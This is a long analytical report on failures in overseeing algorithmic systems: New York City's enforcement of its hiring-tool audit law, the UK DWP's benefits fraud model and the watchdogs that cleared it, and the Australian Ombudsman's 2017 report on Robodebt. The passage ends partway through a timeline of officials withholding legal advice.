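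DCWP took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. It reviewed what these companies had posted and recorded one case of non-compliance. Its staff did not follow the formal procedure in their own Enforcement Workbook or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have given them technical advice.

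The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' audits and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The staff also interviewed officials and searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other employers and vendors that the law might cover. DCWP did not routinely follow up such leads.

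Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations were real. DCWP declined to fully investigate all of them, though it said it might look at some. The Comptroller's count is still more believable than DCWP's, because DCWP skipped its own procedure and other researchers found gaps that are hard to reconcile with DCWP's finding of only one problem among 32 companies. For example, employers must publish the date they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it for 86 percent of the audits they studied. Some employers may have put the date on another page, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them did.

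The 32 companies were also more likely than most to be following the law, because all of them had published something. Even with a thorough review of these companies, DCWP could not have learned how many others were using a covered tool and had published nothing.

Both counts are almost worthless as evidence of fairness. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.40 would add nothing to either total if its paperwork were perfect, while an employer whose tool selected every group at the same rate could add one to both by forgetting to post a date.

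### Why so few people complained

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find employers breaking the law, and it received very few. In September 2024 a spokesperson said the city had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general information line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools.

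Better call handling would solve only part of the problem. DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But applicants who never received a notice often won't know that software assessed them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service that "job-seekers are none the wiser" because they are rejected or hear nothing and don't know why.

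DCWP told the Comptroller that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. But DCWP relied on complaints, and most of the test complaints were misrouted, so it would have had little such evidence even if non-compliance were common.

### DCWP's response and the changes in 2026

DCWP said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised to explain more clearly how to complain, train its staff, track each complaint, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints. The second refusal is more serious, because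 applicants rarely have the information they need to complain.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become DCWP's commissioner. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP also has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, along with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before DCWP contacts them.

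These changes could make DCWP much better at checking audits, but the law still sets no passing score. The city council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Employers that published no audit

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers complied in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They covered 391 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites, and the researchers checked the students' findings.

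The study found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The search could not detect notices that employers sent only after someone had applied.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. It may also have ignored the law, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

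The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the researchers found, only nine were below 0.80. But people in the auditing industry had told the same research group that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason to do this. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fines for publishing nothing. Those fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The researchers report that at least one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80, although it may have stopped using the tool.

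Later searches found more audits, but not many more. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 audit reports from 31 organisations, including about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. They found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although employers still using the tools needed a new audit every year.

### HireVue and the audits that vendors commission

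Some vendors paid for audits before New York required them. HireVue, which sells video interviews and online tests, had drawn criticism for analysing candidates' faces. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about it to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and prominent critic of harmful algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis and that the auditors had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

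The auditors had examined only HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career candidates, relying mainly on documents and conversations with people who had a stake in the tests. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued in Fast Company that their report did not support a claim that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased, because the auditors had not examined the most criticized uses, including facial analysis. The auditors may have been right about the tests they reviewed, but an employer using a different HireVue product could learn little from their conclusion.

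Audits under Local Law 144 later produced figures on HireVue's tools, but these figures have the problems of pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some results. Pooling data from several employers is lawful and would explain the repetition. But with pooled data, someone rejected by JetBlue may be reading figures that are largely about people who applied elsewhere.

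The games company pymetrics had also received favourable findings before Bommasani and colleagues examined its data. Its own researchers had reported no overall disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Outside researchers it funded had inspected seven of its models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings could be correct, because neither group had reported results for real applicants at each position. Bommasani and colleagues could check these results because pymetrics gave them records of individual applications, under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their research.

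## The UK benefits fraud model that two watchdogs found acceptable

Employers in New York had to publish selection rates, though readers could learn little from some of them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, used a fraud-detection model for three years before it published comparable figures. The model flags suspicious requests for an advance on Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income.

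Two watchdogs have issued reassuring findings that cover the model. In January 2023 the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported no evidence that algorithms in the welfare system had harmed claimants. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights that European citizens in the UK kept after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model without taking action. In between, DWP's own analysts found that the model was more than twice as likely to flag a request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. The gap may have a lawful explanation, but neither watchdog has published one.

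### How the model selects requests

New Universal Credit claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first payment arrives, and repay it later. DWP once required applicants for an advance to attend a meeting in person. After it began taking requests online, fraudsters made a suspected 100,000 false requests in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, according to journalist Sam Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). DWP responded by adding several controls, including the model.

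The National Audit Office (NAO) explains how the model works in its report to Parliament, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). DWP trained the model on past requests for advances, so that it learned which details of a claim tended to go with fraud. Since May 2022 the model has scored each new request by its estimated probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews the request. The claimant may have to find more evidence. The caseworker then approves or refuses the advance, and DWP adds the decision to the model's training data.

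Caseworkers do not see the score or know whether the model sent them the request. They also receive some requests that the model scored as low risk, so they can't assume that every request they review is suspicious. A claimant they refuse can appeal or ask again. The model uses age because it can affect the size of an advance, but it uses no other protected characteristic.

DWP has not published the threshold, the full list of inputs or how many requests the model refers. It withheld 17 entries, including the scale of use, from its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

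### The Information Commissioner's inquiry

The ICO's inquiry was mostly about local councils. Deputy commissioner Stephen Bonner (2023) said in the public statement that staff had consulted a range of suppliers, DWP, and 11 councils chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. Many suppliers told the ICO that their products were simple algorithms for reducing paperwork and did not use AI or machine learning. That may be true of council software, but DWP's model does use machine learning.

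According to the ICO's closure record, staff asked what role the algorithms played in decisions and considered whether any system fell under the data protection rule on fully automated decisions. They also asked their own technology specialists for advice on DWP's use of AI. They left each council to judge whether it needed such software. The released parts of the record do not name the advances model or describe any comparison of how often a system flagged different groups.

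DWP made the finding sound firmer in its annual report for 2022-23. Bonner had written that it was "our understanding" that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision. DWP wrote that the ICO "found that there was sufficient and meaningful human involvement". Bonner had also reported no evidence of "any harms", which DWP changed to "any undue harm".

DWP's account could give the impression that the ICO had investigated DWP's own systems, so a member of the public asked the ICO under freedom of information law whether it had. The ICO (2023) replied that its inquiry had considered any relevant DWP systems, so DWP was entitled to say that the inquiry covered it. The ICO refused to release the letter it had sent DWP at the end of the inquiry, saying that disclosure would harm its work as a regulator and that the law protected information given in confidence. Outsiders cannot tell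 what the ICO asked DWP about the model, or whether the letter contained reservations.

### The analysis that DWP kept private

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, thought DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses in its 2023-24 accounts, according to the Public Law Project, a legal charity that had given evidence to the committee. DWP also admitted that a pilot of the model "did not work very well at first".

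DWP completed an analysis in February 2024 but published only the conclusion that the results raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It told the NAO that publishing the results would make the model less effective against fraud.

The Public Law Project later obtained a redacted copy. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP's analysts had found statistically significant differences for every characteristic they examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. The groups differed in how often the model referred them and in how often the referrals proved correct. The redactions hid which age groups or nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people were more or less likely to face a mistaken referral.

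The analysts were unconcerned mainly because a human always made the decision and because they said the safeguards protected everyone, including groups defined by race or sex, which they had not analysed. That argument would excuse a disparity of any size, so it makes the measurements almost irrelevant. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused DWP of a "hurt first, fix later" approach.

In January 2025 the committee asked DWP to share the results. DWP briefed the committee in private in June and published a newer analysis in full on 17 July.

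### What DWP published in July 2025

The new fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. DWP measured two things for each group. One was the share of requests that the model referred to a caseworker. The other was the share of those referrals that were correct, meaning that the caseworker refused the advance. It then expressed each result as a relative likelihood:

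relative likelihood = rate in one group ÷ rate in the comparison group

DWP compared each group with the largest one, which was people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for nationality. The relative likelihood of referral for non-UK nationals was 2.27, so if the model referred 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, it would refer 227 of every 10,000 from non-UK nationals. The relative likelihood of a correct referral was 0.97, which was not statistically different from 1.

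DWP did not publish the rates behind these ratios, so outsiders cannot directly calculate how often the model referred legitimate requests. The last column of the table gives an estimate, assuming that 30 percent of referrals in each comparison group were correct.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Wrongful referral, if 30% are correct in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
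| Aged 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 65 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

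Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44. Caseworkers refuse 30 of those requests, so the other 70 were legitimate. Among 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, the model refers 280. The share referred correctly is 0.58 times the younger group's 30 percent, or 17.4 percent, so caseworkers refuse about 49 and approve 231. A request from the older group is therefore 231 ÷ 70, or 3.3, times as likely to be wrongly referred. For non-UK nationals, caseworkers approve about 161 of 227 referrals, so the ratio is 161 ÷ 70, or 2.3.

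The result for non-UK nationals hardly depends on the assumption that 30 percent of referrals in the comparison group were correct. It would still be 2.3 if only 10 percent were correct, and it would be 2.4 if 60 percent were. Over that same range, the result for people aged 55 to 65 would vary from 2.9 to 4.6.

The figure for people over 65 looks shocking, but they made only 0.1 percent of the requests in the data, and DWP advises caution because the sample is small. Most people of that age cannot claim Universal Credit. Those who can either have a younger partner who qualifies or moved over from an older benefit.

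The same figure does limit what the referral rates for other age groups could have been. The model cannot have referred more than 100 percent of the oldest group's requests, so it must have referred at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2 percent, of the requests from people aged 35 to 44. It referred requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times that rate, which is still fewer than 6 percent of them.

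### The characteristics that DWP did not measure

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP measured only age. It asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, but fewer than 70 percent of the people the model referred had given usable answers. DWP does not analyse a characteristic below that level, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. DWP was more cautious than the New York auditors who published ratios when most of the data was missing, but its policy also means that nobody outside DWP knows whether the model refers women more than men, or Black claimants more than white ones.

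DWP included nationality, illness and couples to understand the model better, and warned readers not to treat them as proxies for protected characteristics. Someone can report an illness without being legally disabled, and a couple may be unmarried. The warning is less convincing for nationality, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include it, although DWP states that nationality is not a protected characteristic.

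DWP could test the model for discrimination by interviewing random samples of the people the model refers and the people it doesn't, and asking both groups about their race, sex and disability. A few thousand answers would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one for nationality. In evidence to the Public Accounts Committee that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this as an excuse, but the word "untestable" is too strong.

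### Equal accuracy or an equal burden

DWP's results could support the conclusion that the model treated non-UK nationals fairly or unfairly. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as referrals of UK nationals, so a caseworker had about as much reason to suspect fraud in either case. But non-UK nationals with legitimate requests were more than twice as likely as their UK counterparts to face extra checks. These two ideas of fairness conflict whenever fraud is more common in one group's requests than in another's.

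An invented example shows why. The model catches 60 percent of the fraud in each group, and 30 percent of its referrals in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent requests | 100 | 200 |
| Referrals | 200 | 400 |
| Correct referrals | 60 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Legitimate requests referred | 140 of 9,900 (1.4%) | 280 of 9,800 (2.9%) |

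People in group B with legitimate requests are twice as likely to face a check. DWP could remove this difference by requiring a higher score before it refers anyone in group B. Suppose it then referred 139 legitimate requests and 90 fraudulent ones from that group. The burden would be equal, with 1.4 percent of legitimate requests checked in each group, but 39 percent of group B's referrals would be correct, compared with 30 percent of group A's, and DWP would miss another 30 frauds. Treating people differently because of their group might also be unlawful. DWP could equalise both accuracy and burden only by catching a smaller share of the fraud in group B.

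DWP writes that nobody yet knows whether an effective fraud model could keep its two measures equal at all times. It adds that a higher rate of fraudulent requests in a group does not mean that its members are more dishonest. Fraudsters lie about who they are, so if a gang sends in requests under invented foreign identities, DWP counts them as requests from non-UK nationals. Genuine non-UK nationals whose claims look similar then face more checks.

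There is no such conflict to justify the results for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them more often and was wrong more often when it did, so DWP could refer fewer of them and both improve accuracy and reduce the burden of referrals. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as expected for some older groups and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

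DWP's test for a good result is weaker than either idea of fairness. It requires only that the two relative likelihoods move in the same direction, so that a group referred less often also has a smaller share of correct referrals. It doesn't check whether the sizes of the two ratios make sense together. Compared with single claimants, couples had a relative likelihood of 0.83 for being referred and 0.24 for a referral being correct, and DWP called this outcome good. But if 30 percent of referrals of single claimants were correct, only about 7 percent of referrals of couples were. Couples with legitimate requests were slightly more likely than single people to face a check, although the model referred couples less often overall.

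DWP also applied the four-fifths rule used in the hiring audits and called a ratio notable if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25. The ratio for couples was 0.24, well below that range.

### What human review can put right

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard". A careful caseworker can prevent the most serious error, refusing money to someone who is entitled to it. But the caseworker gets involved only after DWP has paused the payment, so review cannot spare a legitimate claimant the delay or the search for documents. The NAO notes that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups that the model refers too often.

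DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the model referred and a caseworker approved, compared with a same-day median for requests that no fraud control stopped. Other fraud checks caused the same delay. But the median would still be one day if 60% of people waited one day and the other 40% waited three weeks. DWP did not publish the longer waits, which matter most to someone who needs the money for rent or food. The median also excludes legitimate claimants who gave up or whom caseworkers wrongly refused.

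Human reviewers may also trust a computer too much, which is called automation bias. Computer Weekly observed that the 2024 analysis did not mention it. Hiding the score and mixing in low-risk requests is a sensible precaution, and better than what many organisations do. DWP could show how well it works by publishing how often caseworkers refuse the low-risk requests. If caseworkers refused these nearly as often as the high-risk ones, they would probably be responding to the referral and not to the evidence.

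A refusal is also an imperfect measure of fraud. Suppose a woman who recently arrived from abroad rents a room without a written contract, and a caseworker refuses her advance because she cannot prove her address. DWP counts the referral as correct, and the model learns from the decision that requests like hers are risky. If this happened more often to non-UK nationals, the figure of 0.97 would make the referrals look more accurate than they were. DWP has not published how often appeals succeed or any second check of a sample of refusals, so the size of this problem is unknown.

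DWP has not published the number of legitimate claimants affected either. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it collected data on false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools". In a written answer, *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2025), the minister replied that DWP did not use that term and mentioned the new fairness assessment, which contains ratios rather than numbers of people.

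Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, later wrote to the Public Accounts Committee that over three years caseworkers had refused around 7,000 requests flagged by the model (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). As a rough estimate, the model also delayed about 16,000 legitimate requests in that time if 30 percent of its referrals were correct, or about 63,000 if only 10 percent were.

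### DWP's case for the model, and the replies

DWP argues that the alternatives are worse. Checking nobody would let fraudsters exploit the scheme as they did before 2020, while demanding evidence from everyone would create extra work for all legitimate claimants and might make many wait longer. A model that sends a few percent of requests to a caseworker spares nearly everyone else that work and delay. This is a strong argument for selecting some requests for review, but it does not show that DWP has to accept the current disparities in whom it selects.

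DWP also reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. Without the underlying rates, readers can't tell whether most referrals are right. If caseworkers found fraud in 3 percent of the random sample, they would have found it in about 9 percent of referrals, and about 91 of every 100 people referred would have done nothing wrong. If the rate in the random sample was 20 percent, most referrals would have been correct.

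The description of the random sample is also unclear. DWP says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had come from each category, it would have contained at least half as much fraud as the model's referrals, so the model could not have been more than twice as effective. DWP may instead have drawn the same percentage of requests from each category, or weighted the results. Either method could produce the 2.9 figure, but DWP doesn't say which it used.

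The savings are small. Schofield said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and the NAO found that DWP had no estimate of what the model cost. Selman told Trendall that the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Proportionality matters legally because British law can allow a practice that disadvantages a protected group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

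DWP replies that its controls as a whole have prevented far more fraud than the model has caught directly. It estimates that fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021-22 to £0–60 million in 2024-25. The two ranges overlap, and Schofield acknowledged that DWP does not routinely check random requests to measure the exact proportion that are fraudulent. When a DWP official gave MPs the later range at a hearing in December 2025, one MP objected that the figure "cannot be zero" (transcript, Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Schofield told the same hearing that DWP had used machine learning on advances in "quite a limited way". The model may have contributed to the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

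DWP says it keeps details of the model secret because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. This is plausible for the model's inputs and threshold, since someone who knew that a particular kind of bank account raised the score would use a different one. It is less plausible for the results by group, because knowing that the model refers people aged 55 to 65 too often would be of little use to a fraudster. DWP published such results in 2025, a year after withholding them for this reason.

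Campaigners remain dissatisfied. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the model scored around a million people in a year and that DWP went to court to keep an account of its data risks secret. The group wants DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. Selman had a more modest complaint about the transparency record. Departments may be "marking their own homework", because people can challenge a refusal under freedom of information law but cannot challenge a department for leaving entries out of a transparency record.

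### The Independent Monitoring Authority's closure

The IMA had heard concerns that the model might discriminate against certain nationalities. On 6 August 2026, it published a short summary, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), which announced that DWP had effective safeguards. The IMA also concluded that European citizens protected by the Brexit agreements were not at "any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage" because of the model.

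The IMA cited five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Source of the information | Bearing on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Classified data and a site visit | DWP, with IMA staff examining it | Assured the IMA that nationality is not an input |
| Fairness assessment, 2025 | DWP | Referral 2.27 times as likely for non-UK nationals |
| Transparency record, 2025 | DWP | No separate results |
| NAO report on DWP's accounts | NAO | The IMA does not give the year |
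| ICO's finding, 2023 | Answers from suppliers, councils and DWP | No published comparison by nationality |

Only the first of these was new evidence from the IMA's own work, and DWP supplied it. The IMA cannot describe the material because it is classified, and its summary mentions no test that its staff ran. The staff may still have learned a good deal, because an official who sees the list of inputs can check whether nationality is on it. The IMA is probably right that it isn't. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still refer people of one nationality more often by relying on proxies, and DWP's own figures show that this model did refer non-UK nationals more often.

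The earlier official reports add little. The ICO had relied partly on what DWP told it, so the IMA in effect counted DWP's account twice. The IMA describes the NAO report as an assessment of the use of machine learning on advances. When DWP published its fairness assessment, the most recent such report was the NAO's *DWP report on accounts 2024-25* (2025), which lists its subjects as the level and causes of fraud and error and the auditor's opinion on the accounts, but not fairness between groups. An earlier NAO report did discuss fairness but hardly cleared the model. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the report noted that DWP was running weekly checks because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. In October 2025 the NAO announced that the model was referring too many older claimants and non-UK nationals.

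The IMA's conclusion about disadvantage is hard to reconcile with the figure of 2.27, but it could be correct. DWP's category of non-UK nationals includes people from all over the world, but the IMA is responsible only for citizens of the EU and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Perhaps the model refers those people no more often than UK nationals, and the classified data showed this. Or perhaps the IMA did not regard a request for documents and a day's delay as a disadvantage. The IMA does not say which in its summary.

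The IMA could have settled the matter by publishing one ratio, the likelihood of referral for EU citizens compared with UK nationals. DWP had already published the ratio for all non-UK nationals, so the one for EU citizens would have been of little use to fraudsters.

### Retraining and the next models

The published ratios describe the model as it was in 2024-25, before the retraining that DWP promised. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July, in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published on 3 September. The IMA closed its inquiry after DWP sent the letter but before the committee published it. The IMA's summary cites the 2025 fairness assessment but mentions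 neither the newer one nor the retraining, although DWP had promised the retraining partly because of the nationality gap that the IMA was investigating.

DWP is testing a model that would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). DWP again says that staff will make every decision, and researchers again worry that some claimants will be worse off. A mistaken selection could harm a claimant more here than with an advance. The NAO explains that people under review have two weeks to provide evidence and may lose their payments if they miss the deadline. In 2024-25, when DWP used simpler rules to select claims for review, staff found nothing wrong with 80 percent of those claims.

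## Australia's automated welfare debts and the Ombudsman's 2017 report

The watchdogs that examined Britain's benefits model relied heavily on what DWP told them, though nobody has shown that DWP misled them. Australian officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, while his office was investigating an automated system for recovering welfare debts.

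The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, began the welfare debt scheme that became known as Robodebt in 2015 and fully automated it in September 2016. In April 2017 the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, published a critical report on how the department ran the scheme. He did not decide whether it was lawful, but he accepted that its debts were accurate in a limited sense. Ministers and officials cited him in the scheme's defence. The government stopped basing debts on the disputed calculation alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that such debts had no proper legal basis.

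### How averaging produced false debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually has only the total an employer paid someone over a year and the dates the employer gave for the job. Human Services compared the tax office's figures with the earnings people had reported and asked them to go online to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or confirmed only the annual total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the job, a method called income averaging.

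Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. Her employer mistakenly tells the tax office that she worked there all year, so the system spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
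| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 each time. It bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. It may also add a 10 percent "recovery fee".

With the correct dates, the system would have spread her pay over the first half of the year and found no debt. But even with correct dates, it could wrongly find a debt for a casual worker whose pay rises and falls during a single job.

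Human Services had used averaging before, but its guidelines treated it as a last resort. Staff first asked the person for payslips and could then compel the employer to supply payroll records. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year this way. Under Robodebt, the department stopped asking employers and planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016-17. Robodebt could bill someone before any official had looked at the case, whereas the British model only refers requests to a caseworker.

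### What Glenn criticised

The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. Glenn's staff investigated individual complaints, met officials and read documents that Human Services supplied.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) criticised the department for sending letters that omitted the compliance helpline's number and did not clearly explain averaging. Some people had moved house and first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Others had to find payslips from several years earlier, although the tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Glenn thought it was unfair to require such old payslips, especially when the employer had closed.

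In six of the cases he described, a reassessment cut the debt by between 79 and 100 percent. The debt of a security guard who worked irregular shifts fell from A$3,777.43 to zero. Another debt fell from A$5,874.53 to zero because the woman had left her job in November 2010, but her employer had reported a full year's work. People with correct debts had less reason to complain, so these cases show that large errors happened but not how often.

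During the investigation, Human Services gave people longer to respond, began accepting bank statements and stopped adding the recovery fee automatically for people who replied. Glenn made eight further recommendations, including clearer warnings about averaging and more help with finding evidence, and the department agreed to all of them.

### "Accurate, based on the information which is available"

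Glenn also wrote that he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to Human Services when it made its decision. A debt could be accurate in this sense and still be wrong, if it was calculated correctly from wrong information. Even this limited claim was too generous, because the department also had people's own fortnightly reports. In the invented example, it would have had 13 reports of no income and would have replaced them with an average.

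About 20 percent of the people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing, and critics had called this an error rate. Glenn rejected the term because the letter only asked people to explain a difference, and the share had been similar under the old manual process. He was right about the letters, but the figure doesn't show whether the other 80 percent owed the amounts on their bills. Staff had been much better able to find that out under the manual process because they could get payroll records from employers.

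Glenn asked Human Services whether it had estimated how many debts were too high. It had not, and he concluded that the department could not say how many were wrong or by how much. Yet he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. He suggested that the department test "a sizeable sample", including people who had never replied, but he published his report without waiting for the results.

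Human Services already had some relevant evidence from 2014, when it compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent of them differed. This finding appears in the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the later Royal Commission's report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released the summary, which does not give the size of the differences, so some may have been small.

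### Running a system well and running it lawfully

Officials knew that Glenn's investigation covered whether the scheme followed the law. In an appendix, he explained that under the law, people's income was assessed fortnight by fortnight, and that tax office data was not detailed enough for this to be done accurately. These two facts are most of the argument against averaging, but he did not ask whether an average could lawfully prove a debt.

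The Ombudsman wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements" when discussing whether the software could handle items such as leave pay, allowances and exemptions. But the sentence is easy to read as a finding that the whole scheme was lawful. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on officials' conduct, cites that page for the claim that the Ombudsman found the system consistent with legislative and policy requirements.

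A department can communicate clearly and still demand money that people don't owe. Glenn's recommendations probably helped some people, because anyone who supplied payslips could avoid having their income averaged. But for people who never replied, debts based on averaging were still unlawful, even if the letters were clearer.

### How both sides used the report

Finn Pratt headed the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and legislation. He wrote to Glenn that his department was satisfied that the scheme met legislative requirements, and Glenn printed the letter in an appendix. The Royal Commission found that Pratt did not know his department held legal advice to the contrary, but that he had not checked. Both departments later defended the scheme by citing the Ombudsman's report, including Pratt's letter, so they were in effect citing their own assurance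 under the Ombudsman's name.

Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used the report's wording to deflect criticism, although the Royal Commission found he knew the report did not address the fundamental concerns. His successor, Michael Keenan, also relied on the report, and officials gave him a briefing that attributed statements to it that Glenn had not written. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) quoted the finding that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". Glenn had written that this depended on people finding their income records and entering them properly.

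On the day the report was published, Senator Rachel Siewert objected that the system still averaged the income of people with irregular earnings, according to the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017). A statement in the Tasmanian Times on behalf of TasCOSS, a welfare council, urged the government to follow the Ombudsman's "recommendation to halt this debacle". Glenn had asked only for an evaluation before the scheme expanded, not for a halt.

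### What the departments withheld

A new government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence. Its July 2023 report found that the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office.

Lawyers at Social Services had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 a colleague strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, against the proposal. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its papers, and the version sent to ministers for approval in March 2015 said the department would not change how it assessed income.

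| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Wilson and colleagues meet the Ombudsman's staff and do not mention the 2014 advice |
| 18 January | Social Services asks its lawyers for new advice, which supports averaging as a last resort |
| 19 February | The Ombudsman's office asks for the legal basis of averaging |
| 23 February | Staff draft a reply with both advices attached, and Wilson decides to withhold the 2014 one |
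| 24 February | The office asks again, because a 2015 ministerial briefing had raised the need to change the law |
| 1 March | Social Services sends both advices with a false explanation of why they differ |

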